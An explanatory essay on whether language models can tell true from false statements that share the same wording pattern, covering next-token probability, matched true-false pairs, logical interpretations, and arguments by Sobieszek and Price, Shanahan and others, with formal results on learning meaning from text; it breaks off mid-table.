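# Whether language models can tell truth from falsehood when both follow the same textual pattern

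## What a language model predicts, and what it is for a statement to be true

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text that comes before it. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude are built on such programs. Language models learn from enormous collections of human writing, which contain both true statements and false ones that often differ from them only in a name or a number. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether a program that learns this way can tell the true statements from the false ones, partly because they disagree about how the programs behave and partly because people use the words "tell" and "true" in more than one sense.

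### Predicting the next token

A language model works with pieces of text called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters (Shanahan, 2022, *Talking About Large Language Models*). Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

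A program that can predict text can also write it. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the prediction again. It can take the most probable token every time, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature moves it from the second method toward the first. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the token "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. One model can therefore write different answers to the same question, and a single answer is an imperfect guide to the probabilities behind it.

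To get the probability of a whole sentence, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. These products become tiny very quickly, so researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A model might give the six words of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" the probabilities 0.05, 0.001, 0.6, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.5 (the numbers are invented and assume one token per word). Their natural logarithms add up to about −16.9, so the whole sentence has a probability of about one in 22 million. The word "Canberra" only halves that probability. It is low mainly because a text can open in many ways other than with a remark about Australia's capital, and because each further word can only lower the total.

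Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the training text more probable. At each position, the training program looks up the token that actually comes next and computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The program then averages the loss over many positions. In the invented example, the loss on the last word is 0.69 if the text reads "Canberra". If the text reads "Sydney", and the model gave that name a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave to the token in the text. Jurafsky and Martin therefore remark that these training algorithms have no way to enforce that the generated text is true.

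When training documents continue the same text in different ways, a language model minimizes its loss by matching how often each continuation appears, whether or not it is true. If 100 documents have exactly the same words up to "The capital of Australia is", and 70 continue with "Canberra" and 30 with "Sydney", the average loss at that position is lowest, about 0.61, when the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 would be closer to the facts but would have a higher loss, 1.39. If the counts were reversed, the best prediction would be 0.3 for Canberra and 0.7 for Sydney. But real documents rarely share all their preceding words, and a model can use anything in the earlier text that helps predict which name comes next.

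### Base models and assistants

A model trained only in this way is called a base model. It continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question may well be another question, as on a quiz sheet. Shanahan points out that a question followed directly by its answer is not a very likely sequence of words, whereas an exchange between two named speakers, as in a film script, is much more likely. So a developer who wants answers from a base model can put a short sample dialogue, hidden from the user, before the user's question.

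Post-training makes such devices less necessary. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model with the same cross-entropy loss on a collection of instructions and suitable responses. In preference alignment, annotators, usually human, compare two possible continuations, accepting one and rejecting the other. Developers then use reinforcement learning or a similar method to train the model to produce the accepted kind. The resulting assistant still assigns probabilities to tokens, but those probabilities now reflect human preferences as well as the statistics of found text. Shanahan regards the result as still a model of how human text is distributed, "slightly perturbed". How much the perturbation matters for truth is open to dispute, and a finding about a base model may not hold for the assistant that developers make from it.

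### The matched pair

"The capital of Australia is Canberra" is true and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false. These sentences form a matched pair, identical except for the word that determines whether each is true. With this pair, we can distinguish three properties that usually occur together.

Frequency is how often a string occurs in the training text. Plausibility is how likely the string is in its context, and it does not reduce to frequency, since a sentence that nobody has written before can be plausible. Whether a statement about Australia's capital is true depends on which city is the capital. Plausibility can change while frequency and truth stay the same. After "My brother got one question wrong in the quiz. He wrote that the capital of Australia is", "Sydney" is a more plausible continuation than "Canberra", although the added context changes neither the counts in the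 training text nor which city is the capital.

In Shanahan's examples, "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation of "The first person to walk on the Moon was", "the Shire" of a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring, and "little star" of "Twinkle twinkle". But Armstrong's walk is a fact about the physical world, and Frodo's return is a fact about an imaginary one. For the nursery rhyme, the only fact at issue is that it contains those words.

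Sentences are compared in pairs because a true sentence can have a very low probability, as the one-in-22-million figure suggests. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality? (2025)*, which deals with grammar, predicts that a grammatical sentence's probability depends primarily on how probable its message is. A commonplace falsehood about the weather can therefore easily be more probable than an obscure truth about beetles. Linguists control for this by comparing a grammatical sentence with a similar ungrammatical one that carries the same message.

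A true-false pair cannot be as well controlled, because changing the fact also changes the message. But the rest of the wording stays fixed, so the first five words contribute the same amount to both sums, and the totals differ only by log 0.5 − log 0.2, or about 0.92. (If a name has several tokens, one adds their log probabilities, as *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models (2024)* does for words.) The difference between the totals can still reflect something other than truth. Sydney is the larger and more famous city, and its name may come up more often in many contexts.

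Matched pairs also differ from pairs that test only whether a sentence makes sense. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Anyone who knows what archers do can reject the second sentence without knowing anything about this archer. Knowing what capitals are doesn't help with Canberra and Sydney, because both are Australian cities and either would fit.

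### Truth under an interpretation

So far, "true" has had its ordinary meaning. Logic has a more exact notion of truth, and some authors think that language models lack what this notion requires.

Logicians begin with sentences whose words do not yet stand for anything. The Lean community's *Semantics of First Order Logic* gives the example of asking whether every natural number that is "fancy" is also "tall". The question has no answer until someone specifies which numbers are fancy and which are tall. An interpretation supplies this information. *Interpretations in Predicate Calculus* defines it as a non-empty collection of objects, called the domain, together with an assignment that gives each name an object from the domain and each predicate a rule. The rule returns true or false for every object, or for every pair of objects if the predicate expresses a relation. A simple sentence is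 then true if its predicate returns true for the objects its names stand for. A sentence beginning "every" is true if what follows holds of each object in the domain.

The domain in this example has three objects: a country, an inland city where that country's parliament sits, and a larger city on a harbour. The table gives three interpretations. In all three, the name "Australia" stands for the country, and the relation "is the capital of" holds between exactly one city and the country. The interpretations differ in the remaining choices.

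| Interpretation | "Canberra" names | "Sydney" names | City that "is the capital of" picks out | "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | inland city | harbour city | inland city | true | false |
| Names exchanged | harbour city | inland city | inland city | false | true |
| Relation changed | inland city | harbour city | harbour city | false | true |

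The wording of each sentence stays the same from row to row, and so do the three objects. As the Open Logic Project's *Extensionality* explains, one can stipulate which things a predicate is true of without carrying over the meaning of the English word. One could imagine people who use "capital" for a country's largest city, as in the last row, but the stipulation doesn't require this.

English sentences normally already have an interpretation, and to call the Sydney sentence false is to say that it is false under its ordinary interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* calls such sentences fully interpreted. (Logicians use the word "model" for an interpretation that makes a sentence true, which has nothing to do with language models.) The same entry notes that "S is true in I" is only a paraphrase of "S, when interpreted as in I, is true", so the formal definition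 relies on ordinary truth and does not replace it. The definition also does not explain how speakers came to use "Canberra" for one city and not the other. Sometimes a time has to be specified too, since a sentence may be true today and false tomorrow, and the documents in a training collection come from many different dates.

### Three senses of telling true from false

The claim that a model can tell the members of a matched pair apart may mean that the model gives the true statement more probability, that its internal states differ in a way that correlates with truth, or that it judges correctly when asked. Each meaning requires a different measurement.

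For probability, one compares the two sums of logarithms, or the probabilities of the two answers after a question. A single pair proves little, because a coin toss would get it right half the time. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define a model's knowledge of a fact over many pairs. They take all the correct ways of giving the answer and all the plausible wrong answers, form every pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and compute

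K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

and then average this over different phrasings of the question. Say the correct answers are "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra", and the wrong ones "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth". That makes six pairs. If "the city of Canberra" scores below "Sydney" and everything else comes out right, K is 5/6. The one failure may have nothing to do with geography, since the longer answer has more tokens and each of them lowers its probability. For this reason Gekhman and colleagues also use a version of the score that adjusts for length.

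Their definition works with any way of scoring answers, so it can serve for the other two senses as well. To examine internal states, researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its prediction, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to sort correct answers from incorrect ones. To measure judgement, they put the question and a proposed answer to the model, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probability of the word "True". A high K on this last score does not by itself amount to judging correctly. A model that gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for Canberra and 0.8 for Sydney ranks the pair in the right order and still endorses both. (Whether numbers like these match how often the answers are right is the separate matter of calibration.)

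A model's probabilities and its judgements can differ because they concern different strings. Hu and Levy give an example from grammar. A researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet". Alternatively, the researcher can quote those words to the model, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the question. A model that did the second task perfectly would give the same probabilities in both cases, but models are not guaranteed to do so.

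The continuation a model gives the most probability can differ from its answer to a question about the same fact. Suppose a model has learned from careless writing in which "The capital of Australia is" usually continues with "Sydney", and also from trivia pages on which the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" usually precedes a correction. It could then give "Sydney" more probability than "Canberra" when completing the sentence, yet answer the question correctly. Another model might give "Canberra" more probability but answer "yes" to nearly every question, including the one about Sydney.

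Internal states need more care to interpret, because any two different sentences produce somewhat different activations. A difference in activations is evidence that a model distinguishes truth from falsehood only if it tracks truth across many pairs of sentences, and preferably across many subjects. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs (2024)* cautions that a probe trained on one or a few datasets may pick up spurious features of those datasets. For example, if the true sentences in a dataset named the smaller of two cities more often, a probe could do well by tracking city size.

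Even if a probe finds information about truth in a model's activations, the model may not use it to select the next token. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive Dissonance* that a probe's success does not show that the model uses the feature in question, nor does its failure rule that out. A model can also produce correct outputs without a general internal signal of truth. It might store every capital as a separate association, so that "Australia" raises the probability of "Canberra" and "France" raises that of "Paris", with no feature common to the true sentences. Such a model could get every capital right, yet a probe that had learned to separate true sentences about capitals from false ones could be useless on sentences about chemistry.

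## The argument that a text predictor cannot tell true from false

Sobieszek and Price (2022) give the fullest version of the argument in *Playing Games with AIs*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. They write about GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, but they mean the argument to cover its successors as well, even one with unlimited training. They find it unhelpful to describe the model as having syntax without semantics. They think it can translate, write computer code and complete analogies, but not tell the truth.

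### Four premises and three limits

Sobieszek and Price do not number their steps, but the argument comes down to four premises:

1. A language model learns only regularities in text.
2. True statements, errors and fiction show no textual difference that marks which of them describe the actual world.
3. Particular facts follow no common rule, so a model has to memorise them, and it loses some of them in compression.
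4. The word "truthfully" in a prompt refers only to the world of the text in which it stands.

They conclude that a language model cannot reliably produce statements that are true of the actual world, and that it produces plausible ones instead.

Compression matters to the argument because no program can store a separate probability for every possible string. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the possible strings of just 18 tokens outnumber the atoms in the universe. Training therefore favours regularities that cover many strings at once, and Sobieszek and Price see these as the source of the model's abilities. For instance, the procedure for rearranging the symbols in a piece of code is much shorter than a list of everything it can produce. A model that has learned the procedure can apply it to inputs that were not in its training data.

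Facts are hard to compress. Nobody can work out where a politician was born from the birthplaces of a thousand others, so the shortest accurate description of such a list is more or less the list itself. A model with limited capacity will store some of the entries accurately and others only roughly.

The premise about textual differences concerns the mixture of texts that a model learns from, which includes mistakes, novels, metaphors and discussions of what might have happened, as well as millions of correct sentences. To predict the next word of a detective novel, a model has to fit the novel, whether or not it matches the actual world. A text's claim to be true doesn't help, because novels make that claim too. Sobieszek and Price infer that a model cannot separate true texts from false ones during training.

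They make a similar point about prompts. A user who writes "Answer the question truthfully" means truthfully about the world the user lives in, but a truthful witness in a detective novel describes the world of the novel. "Truthfully" works like "here", which refers to a different place depending on where someone says it. On their view, nothing leads the model to favour the user's world over any other that would make the text coherent.

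Sobieszek and Price derive three limits on what a language model can do from these considerations. One is the regularity limit: a model can give the right continuation only if right answers form a regularity in language. Another is the priming limit: the user must be able to elicit the right continuation through the prompt alone. "When was Bernoulli born?" could refer to several mathematicians, and a longer prompt solves the problem. But no prompt will get a model trained in 2020 to report on the 2022 Winter Olympics. The regularity limit could equally explain this failure, since the training text contained no reports of the event to learn from. Sobieszek and Price call a task that neither limit rules out a game, and think that GPT-3 can play a great many games.

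The modal limit (“modal” means relating to possibility and necessity) is the one that concerns truth. A model cannot produce the desired continuation if that continuation has to be reliably true of the actual world. In this account, the model has learned a blend of the actual world and many possible ones, and its statements are about what could be the case.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, the claim that no textual difference marks the actual world. The premise about the word "truthfully" depends on this claim too. If factual writing differs from fiction in ways that a model can detect, a prompt written like an encyclopedia entry could produce factual continuations, whatever "truthfully" refers to. The premise about the loss of facts in compression gives the argument less support, because that loss would cause mistakes even in a model trained only on true statements, and a person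 who has forgotten a birthplace can sometimes still reject a wrong one.

Sobieszek and Price weaken that claim themselves when they write that the only regularity that helps GPT remember facts is "the biases in our retelling of them". If people retell what happened more often than they tell any particular alternative, then true statements differ statistically from false ones in the text. The difference is often small and may vanish for some subjects, but a program that learns from statistics could use it.

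Premise 2 also treats fiction and error alike, but I think they differ. Novels usually differ from news reports in style, and they often come with a title page or a review that identifies them as fiction. A sincere mistake in an encyclopedia looks like the correct entries around it because its author believed it, so a model could detect it only by comparing it with other texts.

Developers could train a model only on factual writing, or label each text as factual or not. Sobieszek and Price doubt that either would do much to help it tell true from false. Labelling would sacrifice these models' great advantage of learning from unlabelled text. Non-fiction also contains many sentences that look false out of context. And facts would remain as hard to compress as before, so the model might only get better at making plausible statements about our world.

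### John Prescott's birthplace

The British politician John Prescott was born in Prestatyn, Wales, on 31 May 1938. When GPT-3 wrote about him, it gave his birthplace as Hull and was close on the year. Prescott studied in Hull and later represented it in Parliament. Sobieszek and Price explain that the model had learned that a town connected with the person belongs at this point in a biography, and that Prescott is much more strongly connected with Hull than with Prestatyn.

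Guessing that a politician was born in the place they represent is sensible if most politicians were. Suppose that 60 percent of British politicians were (an invented figure). A model that has lost the individual birthplaces gets its best training score by giving the constituency a probability of 0.6. Its top guess will be right for most politicians but wrong for Prescott.

Readers also find these errors hard to catch. Sobieszek and Price describe an experiment in which psychologists asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. More than half of the participants answered "two", although most of them knew that the man with the Ark was Noah. Writing Hull instead of Prestatyn is roughly the same kind of error as writing Moses instead of Noah.

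The Prescott example is weak evidence, though. It is a single continuation, and GPT-3 may have sampled "Hull" even though it gave "Prestatyn" a higher probability. The example also bears more on memory than on the mixture of truth and falsehood, since nothing in it suggests that GPT-3 was trained on a false biography and treated it as true.

The same article contains evidence on the other side. To unmask a machine in a Turing test, where an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers, Sobieszek and Price recommend asking obscure trivia, because GPT-3 is suspiciously good at it. Trivia consists largely of facts that no rule ties together, so compression must leave a lot of them intact. They also repeat Prescott's true birthplace for the benefit of future AIs. This is a joke, but it relies on the idea that a true sentence in the training text can help a model.

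### Other versions of the argument

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) make a different objection in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times opinion piece. They argue that language models lack the ability to explain. Someone who lets go of an apple can describe it falling and predict that the next one will fall. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity, and so rules out its falling without gravity. In their view, human minds can learn only certain kinds of language and conjecture only certain kinds of explanation. Machine learning programs, they argue, have no such limits, so they can learn that the earth is flat as well as that it is round, and are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

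Sobieszek and Price attribute the problem to the text, while Chomsky and his co-authors attribute it to the learner. Their example of the earth can mean either that a program would learn that the earth is flat from one collection of texts and round from another, or that a program trained on both would have no way to prefer one claim to the other. Only the second would show that models cannot tell true from false in the text they actually learn from, which contains both.

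In Shanahan's example, Alice asks her friend Bob and a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Shanahan argues that the language model inside the chatbot has at most learned that "Burundi" is likely to follow the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is", which is different from knowing where Burundi is. He compares this to knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", which can't amount to knowing "that twinkle twinkle little" because the phrase makes no claim.

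Shanahan is right that knowing about words is different from knowing about countries, but one can still be a good guide to the other. A thermometer's reading is a position on a scale, not the temperature itself, but we can still learn the temperature from it. Shanahan accepts that a language model encodes knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but he also makes the stronger claim that whatever mechanisms a model uses internally "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the word sequences it predicts. That doesn't follow from the difference between the two kinds of knowledge. If people usually write "Burundi" because Burundi is there, a mechanism that tracks what they write will be indirectly sensitive to where Burundi is.

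Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies arguing that a language model can't have beliefs because it is "just" a next-token predictor, which is how many readers had understood him. He says his point was about when the word "belief" fits without caveats, and he describes a scale of systems that it fits increasingly well. The scale runs from the bare language model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger program, through chatbots, systems that can take in images, and systems that can fetch web pages or run code, to robots. A simple chatbot falls short because it cannot go to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full of water. On this reading, Shanahan's argument is compatible with a model that gives true statements more probability than false ones. He regrets several sentences that invited misreading, but he does not return to the one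 about internal mechanisms.

Van Roy (2023), in *ChatGPT and the concept of 'truth'*, a short discussion paper for a forum on ChatGPT in higher education, argues that one can determine whether a statement is true only by using a model of the world. He says that people imagine a piece of reality and see whether the statement holds in it, while language models arrange text by similarity and have nothing comparable. In logic, too, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, but Van Roy adds a claim about how anyone finds out which it is. A librarian with no mental picture of Burundi can still find out where it is by comparing a few reference books. Van Roy also asserts that training on text doesn't produce an internal model of the world, but researchers can investigate whether it does.

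*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) takes the argument furthest, saying that AI systems cannot make truthful claims because they output exactly what their architecture and data dictate, and truth is not a relevant criterion for their responses. The same reasoning would make truth irrelevant to a pocket calculator's answers. A calculator's output also depends entirely on its construction and the keys someone presses, yet people judge it by whether the sums are right.

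The psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that language models lack propositions, which are what sentences state and what can be true or false. Mácha's preprint *Language Without Propositions* (2026) develops this idea and separates two problems. The truth source problem is that neither the training text nor the user's prompt reliably identifies which statements are true. The truth representation problem is that the model has no internal representation of propositions, so truth and falsity cannot constrain what it writes. Mácha holds that each problem could exist without the other. A model given only true statements might still represent them badly, and a model that could represent any proposition would still need to be given true ones.

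By this distinction, Sobieszek and Price combine two different complaints. Their claim that text does not mark which statements describe the actual world is about the source of truths, while their claim that compression blurs facts is about representation. Remedying or refuting one would leave the other in place.

Mácha considers representation the deeper problem, and cites research on editing models. When researchers corrected a model's belief about the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek", the probability of "Moscow" as the capital of Russia went down. That should not happen in a model with a separate record for each proposition. This is decent evidence that facts share storage, but weaker evidence that the model has no representation of propositions at all, since its records of them could overlap. Mácha also argues that a system must represent truth internally to produce only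 true statements. The calculator is again a counterexample, because it gives true sums without representing truth.

### No guarantee, or no evidence

These arguments tend to move between two conclusions. The first is that a statement can be false however often people have written it, so text does not guarantee truth. The second is that people are no more likely to write a statement if it is true than if it is false, so text gives no evidence of truth. Only the second would show that a text predictor *cannot* tell true from false. If only the first is true, a predictor could still be right much more often than chance.

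Van Roy's paper shows how easy it is to move from the weaker conclusion to the stronger. He says that nobody can assume ChatGPT's output is true and that users must verify every statement, which is a point about guarantees. He ends by calling ChatGPT inadequate for any task in which truth matters. But people use fallible sources for such tasks all the time, including each other, and check them more carefully when more is at stake. Sobieszek and Price use the word "reliably" when they state the modal limit, which sounds like a point about guarantees, but they deny evidence with their premise that a model cannot separate true texts from false ones in training.

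Training rewards the more common continuation, so there is no guarantee that a model will favor the true one. Lopez-Paz (2026) points out in *Against All Likelihood* that a lie repeated a million times becomes probable without becoming true. Yet Lopez-Paz also thinks that the statement that Paris is the capital of France "is probable because it is true". We trust it because newspapers, teachers, friends and encyclopedias agree on it, and they would be unlikely to agree by accident.

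A small calculation shows how much such agreement can be worth. Suppose that writers who mention Australia's capital name either Canberra or Sydney, that each is right with probability p, and that they make up their minds independently. Someone who starts with no preference and then reads k documents that say Canberra and m that say Sydney should hold the odds

P(Canberra is the capital) / P(Sydney is the capital) = (p / (1 − p))^(k − m)

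With p = 0.7, seven documents for Canberra and three for Sydney give odds of about 30 to 1 that Canberra is the capital, or a probability of 97 percent. If 100 documents split 70 to 30, the odds are more than 500 trillion to 1, but the prediction that minimises the loss on them still gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7. The text can therefore make the answer almost certain while the next-word probability remains far from certain.

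The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that writers err independently. If the seven documents for Canberra all copied a single page, and the three for Sydney were independent, the seven would count as one and the odds would favour Sydney by more than 5 to 1. Much of the internet is copied. A shared source of error, such as a popular misconception, also makes the calculation unreliable.

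A more troubling assumption is that p is above one half, which the counts can't establish. If Sydney were the capital and writers were right only 30 percent of the time, a 70 to 30 split in favour of Canberra would be exactly as likely. I think this is the best case for saying that text gives no evidence. The natural reply is that a model is trained on far more than these counts. Its training text also places parliament and the embassies in Canberra, and includes corrections, which mostly change Sydney to Canberra. Whether such connections are enough, or whether a consistent reinterpretation of all of them would fit the text equally well, depends on formal results about what text can reveal of meaning.

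A related answer to the no-evidence claim is based on why people write what they write. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design for an AI system that treats its training data as acts of communication. The system receives the sentence "the capital is Canberra" as the fact that a certain person asserted it, which holds whether or not the person was right. It must then consider the statement's truth as one possible explanation for why the person asserted it. An ordinary language model has no such built-in step. It would have to learn an equivalent step because doing so improved its predictions, and only experiments can show whether it does.

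Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if true and false statements were indistinguishable, ordinary statistical pressures would make a base model produce falsehoods. But that condition can hold for some facts, such as a stranger's birthday that appears once in the training text, and fail for others, such as the capital of Australia.

### Learning from what other people say

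The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, a blog post, answered the New York Times piece within days. To the complaint that ChatGPT could learn false facts from false training data, he replied: "how could it be otherwise?" Any learner that gets all its information from a source will absorb the source's errors if nothing contradicts them. (Aaronson was on leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, and says that nobody there asked him to write the post.)

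Aaronson's reply answers the simpler form of the complaint. A program trained only on flat-earth texts has no special defect if it learns that the earth is flat. The reply does not settle what a model will do when its training text contains both views, which is the usual situation and the one that experiments on mixed training text examine.

One commenter, Michael, objected that Chomsky and his co-authors were writing about what a system is capable of, while Aaronson had discussed only its output. Michael argued that a system that cannot imagine how things might have been otherwise cannot determine whether a claim fits the world, however true its output seems. Aaronson replied sarcastically that, by that reasoning, language models only seem to write working code. I have some sympathy with both. Good output doesn't prove that a system works in a particular way internally. But someone who says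 that a model can never tell true from false is also making a prediction about its output, and frequent success counts against that prediction.

People, too, know most things because somebody told them. Most people who can name Rwanda's southern neighbour have never been to the border. Shanahan lists the ways in which people find out whether a sentence is true: they look for themselves, consult Wikipedia or a book, ask someone knowledgeable, think it through, or argue it out with others. Several of these methods only provide more text or testimony. If text carried no evidence of truth, much of what people think they know would not count as knowledge, any more than what a model learns from text.

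People do not keep fact and fiction entirely separate either. Bottou and Schölkopf (2025), in *The Fiction Machine*, describe language models as machines for writing stories that are coherent but need not be factual, and they conclude that people are fiction machines too. Their example is a question about how a battle might have gone if the general had chosen differently. Most people have no experience of battle to draw on, so they answer from what they have read about battles, some of it invented.

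A defender of the argument can answer that people do not rely on testimony alone. Someone who has used a map to find her way through a city has learned something about maps in general, which gives her a reason to trust the map of a city she has never visited. In terms of the calculation, she has checked p against the world. A base model never makes such a check and has only written reports of checks that people have made.

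People can also look for independent sources and consider who has a motive to lie. A user might imitate this by asking a language model the same question in several guises, such as a physician and a historian. Lopez-Paz proposes such a procedure, where the model keeps only what the answers have in common, but he warns that the contexts of one model are not independent sources. Comparing them can expose an answer that depends on how the question is framed. However, an error found throughout the training text will appear in every answer.

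These are good answers, and they show that people are better placed than a program that has only ever had text, but they do not show that the text contains no evidence. The traveller's advantage is greatest for things near her own experience. For a stranger's date of birth, she depends on records about as much as the model does. The answers are also weaker when a developer lets a model search the web and run code, since it can then check at least some claims against something outside its training text.

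### What each premise predicts

Sobieszek and Price argue from the nature of language models, but their premises have consequences that researchers can check.

If models learn only regularities in text, a base model should do no better than guessing on facts that left no trace in its training data, such as the result of a later election that nobody could have foreseen. It may still answer questions that nobody has answered in print, if it has learned a rule that leads to the answer. The premise is close to a description of how training works, and few people on either side would expect it to be false.

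The claim that nothing in the text marks the actual world predicts much more. If a developer trained a model on text in which true and false statements were equally common and had the same style, the model should give both members of a matched pair the same probability on average, whatever kind of error produced the false ones. Where the falsehood is more common, the model should give it the higher probability. A probe trained on one subject should fail on unrelated ones. If the model instead gives true statements a higher probability when frequency and style don't favour them, then text contains a mark of truth that Sobieszek and Price overlooked. This result would have to hold for several kinds of falsehood, because scattered mistakes may be easier to detect than a consistent false theory.

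If compression causes the errors, they should be most common for arbitrary facts that few documents mention, and less common for facts that follow from a rule. The wrong answers should be close to the right ones, as with Hull, such as a related town or a nearby year. More storage and more repetition should reduce the errors, which would count against the view that no amount of training can help. Even if compression does cause the errors, a model might still be able to detect that it has lost a fact, and then lower its confidence or say that it doesn't know.

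If the premise about the word "truthfully" is right, adding it to a prompt will not make answers more accurate. The best test is a question that most people get wrong, since a switch to a more sober style alone should not make the model's answer more accurate there. Researchers would need to count refusals separately, because a model that responds to "truthfully" by answering fewer questions will make fewer false statements even if it is no better at telling true statements from false ones.

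## Whether telling truth from falsehood requires a symbolic interpretation

Because logic defines truth relative to an interpretation, some authors infer that a system must itself interpret its symbols before it can separate true sentences from false ones. That could mean any of three claims:

- The system's symbols must have a connection to things in the world, so that "Canberra" stands for a city and does not merely turn up near certain other words.
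- The system must compute with explicit logical structure, so that "not", for example, always turns a true sentence into a false one and a false one into a true one.
- A symbolic system, such as a program that checks proofs, must check the output.

A system can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others, so the claims need separate evidence. For example, a thermometer has a connection to the world but no logical structure, and the reverse is true of a pocket calculator.

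### What a learner can recover from assertions

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument that symbols need a connection to the world. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In one of their thought experiments, a program reads a lot of computer code but never sees what the code does when it runs. Critics replied that code contains clues about what it does. For example, programmers write tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", in which the second instruction stops the program with an error unless x equals 3. Because programmers usually expect their tests to pass, a learner can take most assertions to be true.

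*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) turns this reply into a mathematical question. It gives the learner more help than any text would. The learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a chosen context, and it always receives a correct answer, but it never receives the value itself. It must use the answers to build a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot make queries, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

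The learner succeeds in languages where an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In sums of whole numbers, for example, 2+6 is always 8. To represent 2+6, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals 2+6. It stops at the first match, "8", and uses that string's position in the list as the representation. The search for 4+4 also stops at "8", so both sums get the same representation. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the original expression.

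The learner can now identify which expressions are equal, but not what any of them stands for. If the expressions are sentences whose values are truth and falsehood, it can sort them into two groups. But swapping truth and falsehood throughout wouldn't change which sentences are equal, so the learner needs some further reason to call one group true.

In many languages the value of an expression depends on where it occurs, as with variables in a program or pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner can fail on such languages. Their example is a family of languages whose short programs compare a number n with a number M. Each program contains its own n, while M is the same throughout a language and can't be read from any program. The learner can ask whether "n is less than M" has the same value as "True". Suppose it asks for n = 5, 80 and 1,000, and the answer is yes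 each time. M could then be 1,001, or it could be infinite, which the family also allows. These give different answers for n = 2,000. However many questions the learner asks before it stops, some finite M fits the answers as well as infinity does, so no learner can handle every language in the family.

This result supports Bender and Koller less than it may seem to. A learner that could run the programs and watch their output would also fail, because any finite number of runs would leave both possibilities open. The failure also depends on n having no limit. If n cannot exceed a million, the learner can find M in about 20 questions by halving the range each time, as Merrill and colleagues note. They also require the learner to make no mistakes. They do not claim to prove anything about natural languages, although they expect the added complexity to make learning harder.

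### Entailment in a language of three worlds

Another clue to meaning in ordinary text is that people tend to write what they believe. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) studies what a perfect model of such text could reveal about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is. For instance, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat".

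Their toy language has seven utterances and three possible worlds. Each utterance is a string of three binary digits, and a 1 in the first, second or third position means the utterance is true in world 1, 2 or 3. So 100 is true only in world 1, 110 is true in worlds 1 and 2, and 111 is true in all three. The language leaves out 000, which would be true in none. Each writer believes one of the worlds is actual and produces a series of utterances. The text ends with 111, which conveys no information and serves as a full stop.

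Anyone who knows the code can see that 100 entails 110, because 110 has a 1 wherever 100 does. A language model has to treat the strings as arbitrary labels and can only learn how often they occur together.

In the simplest version of the theory, writers choose at random among the utterances that are true in the world they believe in. A writer who believes in world 1 can choose 100, 101, 110 or 111, each with a probability of 1/4. If a third of the writers believe in each world, the probability that a text begins with 100 followed by 110 is 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/48. The test for entailment is then

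x entails y exactly when P(x, then y) = P(x, then x again)

A writer can repeat x in any world where x is true, but can add y only if y is also true in that world. The two probabilities are therefore equal only if y is true in every world where x is true.

| x | y | P(x, then y) | P(x, then x) | Does x entail y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 1/48 | 1/48 | yes |
| 110 | 100 | 1/48 | 1/24 | no |
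| 100 | 011 | 0 | 1/48 | no |
| 011 | 111 | 1/24 | 1/24 | yes |

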